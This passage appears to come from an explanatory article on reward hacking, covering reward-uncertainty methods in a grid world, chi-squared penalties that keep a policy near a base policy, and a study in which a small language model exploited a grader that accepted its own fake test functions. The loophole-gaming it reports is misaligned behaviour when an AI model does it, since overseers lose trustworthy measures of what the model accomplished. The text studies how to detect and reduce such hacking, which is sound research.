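In a grid world with three traps that gave a tempting but false reward, this reduced visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274, and lowered the average reward from 165.87 to 1.23. Much of the original reward came from the traps, so a large drop was intended. But reaching the goal is worth 10 points, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the agent often didn't get there. In another test, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0.

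Singha reports that the gap between the observed and true return in that test shrank to 3.2, but the observed return was 9.1 and the true return −4.0, a gap of 13.1. That is still much smaller than the original gap of 77.6.

The annotators were simulated, and Singha programmed one to rate the traps erratically, so disagreement was a reliable warning by design. With the hand in front of the camera, all the evaluators might have agreed that it was grasping the object, and the method would have measured little uncertainty. The formula also works badly for negative values, because uncertainty makes a bad action look better. An action worth −8 with the same uncertainty scores −2.

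### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach is to discourage the agent from entering unfamiliar situations, where the reward is wrong, instead of correcting the reward there. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, defines reward hacking by comparing the trained policy with a base policy. This suggests penalizing the trained policy for visiting situations much more often than the base policy does.

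The paper recommends measuring this by the chi-squared divergence (χ²). To calculate it, one squares the new policy's share of visits to each combination of situation and action, divides the square by the base policy's share, adds up the results and subtracts 1. Language model developers more often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between action probabilities, which grows much more slowly. If a policy always does something that the base policy did once in 10,000 times, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 9.2 and χ² is 9,999.

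The reason for using χ² is that it limits how much harm the errors can do. Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations. If ρ is positive, then

true gain ≥ (specified gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

In the earlier example with 100 behaviours, ten earn any specified reward. Nine of those are good, but the top scorer is worthless. The base policy picks among all 100 at random, so the correlation between specified and true reward is 0.92 and the average true reward is 0.09.

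| New policy | χ² | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random among the ten that earn reward | 9 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Always picks the top scorer | 99 | 0 | 0 |

A suitable penalty on χ² would steer the learner towards the first policy, which has a slightly lower specified reward but is ten times better than the base policy under the true reward.

The penalty needs a base policy worth staying close to. An untrained robot arm has none, since its random movements almost never stack a brick. The penalty also discourages new and better solutions along with loopholes, so it would discourage a surprising but excellent move in Go. Estimating how often a policy visits each situation is harder than comparing the probabilities of its actions.

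### Anchoring a language model under a different prompt

A language model already behaves reasonably before reinforcement learning, so it can serve as its own base policy. But a strong penalty for departing from that policy also prevents the model from learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by training the model under one prompt and penalising changes under another.

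They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems, starting with an instruction that told it to act as a programmer. The grader had a loophole. It accepted a test function written by the model, as long as the function ran without an error. During training, the method also has the model answer problems without the instruction and penalises it when those answers drift from the original model's.

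The table gives results under the programmer instruction. "Inoculation prompting" means training the model with an instruction that encourages cheating, in the hope that it won't cheat when no such instruction is given.

| Training method | Problems solved | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No safeguard | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary penalty for changing | 40.7% | 0.0% |
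| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| Penalty under the other prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The new penalty almost eliminated hacking and reduced the share of problems solved by about 1 percentage point. The ordinary penalty also stopped hacking but removed most of the benefit of training. The differences in problems solved are uncertain because results varied by several points between training runs, but the difference in hacking is too large for that variation to explain. The new method takes extra computing because the model must generate a second set of answers during training.

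The penalty worked even under the programmer instruction, which is a little surprising because it didn't apply there directly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it made the model less likely to try the loophole, so training had fewer chances to reinforce it. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which they trained the same model on written examples of cheating so that it didn't have to discover the trick. There, the penalty reduced cheating under other prompts from about 70% to 11%, but the model still cheated 74% of the time under the prompt used in training.

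The reinforcement learning results come from one small model and one loophole that the model never used before training. A penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour can't remove bad behaviour that the model already has. The grader still accepts the fake test function, so a model that finds the loophole would earn the full reward.
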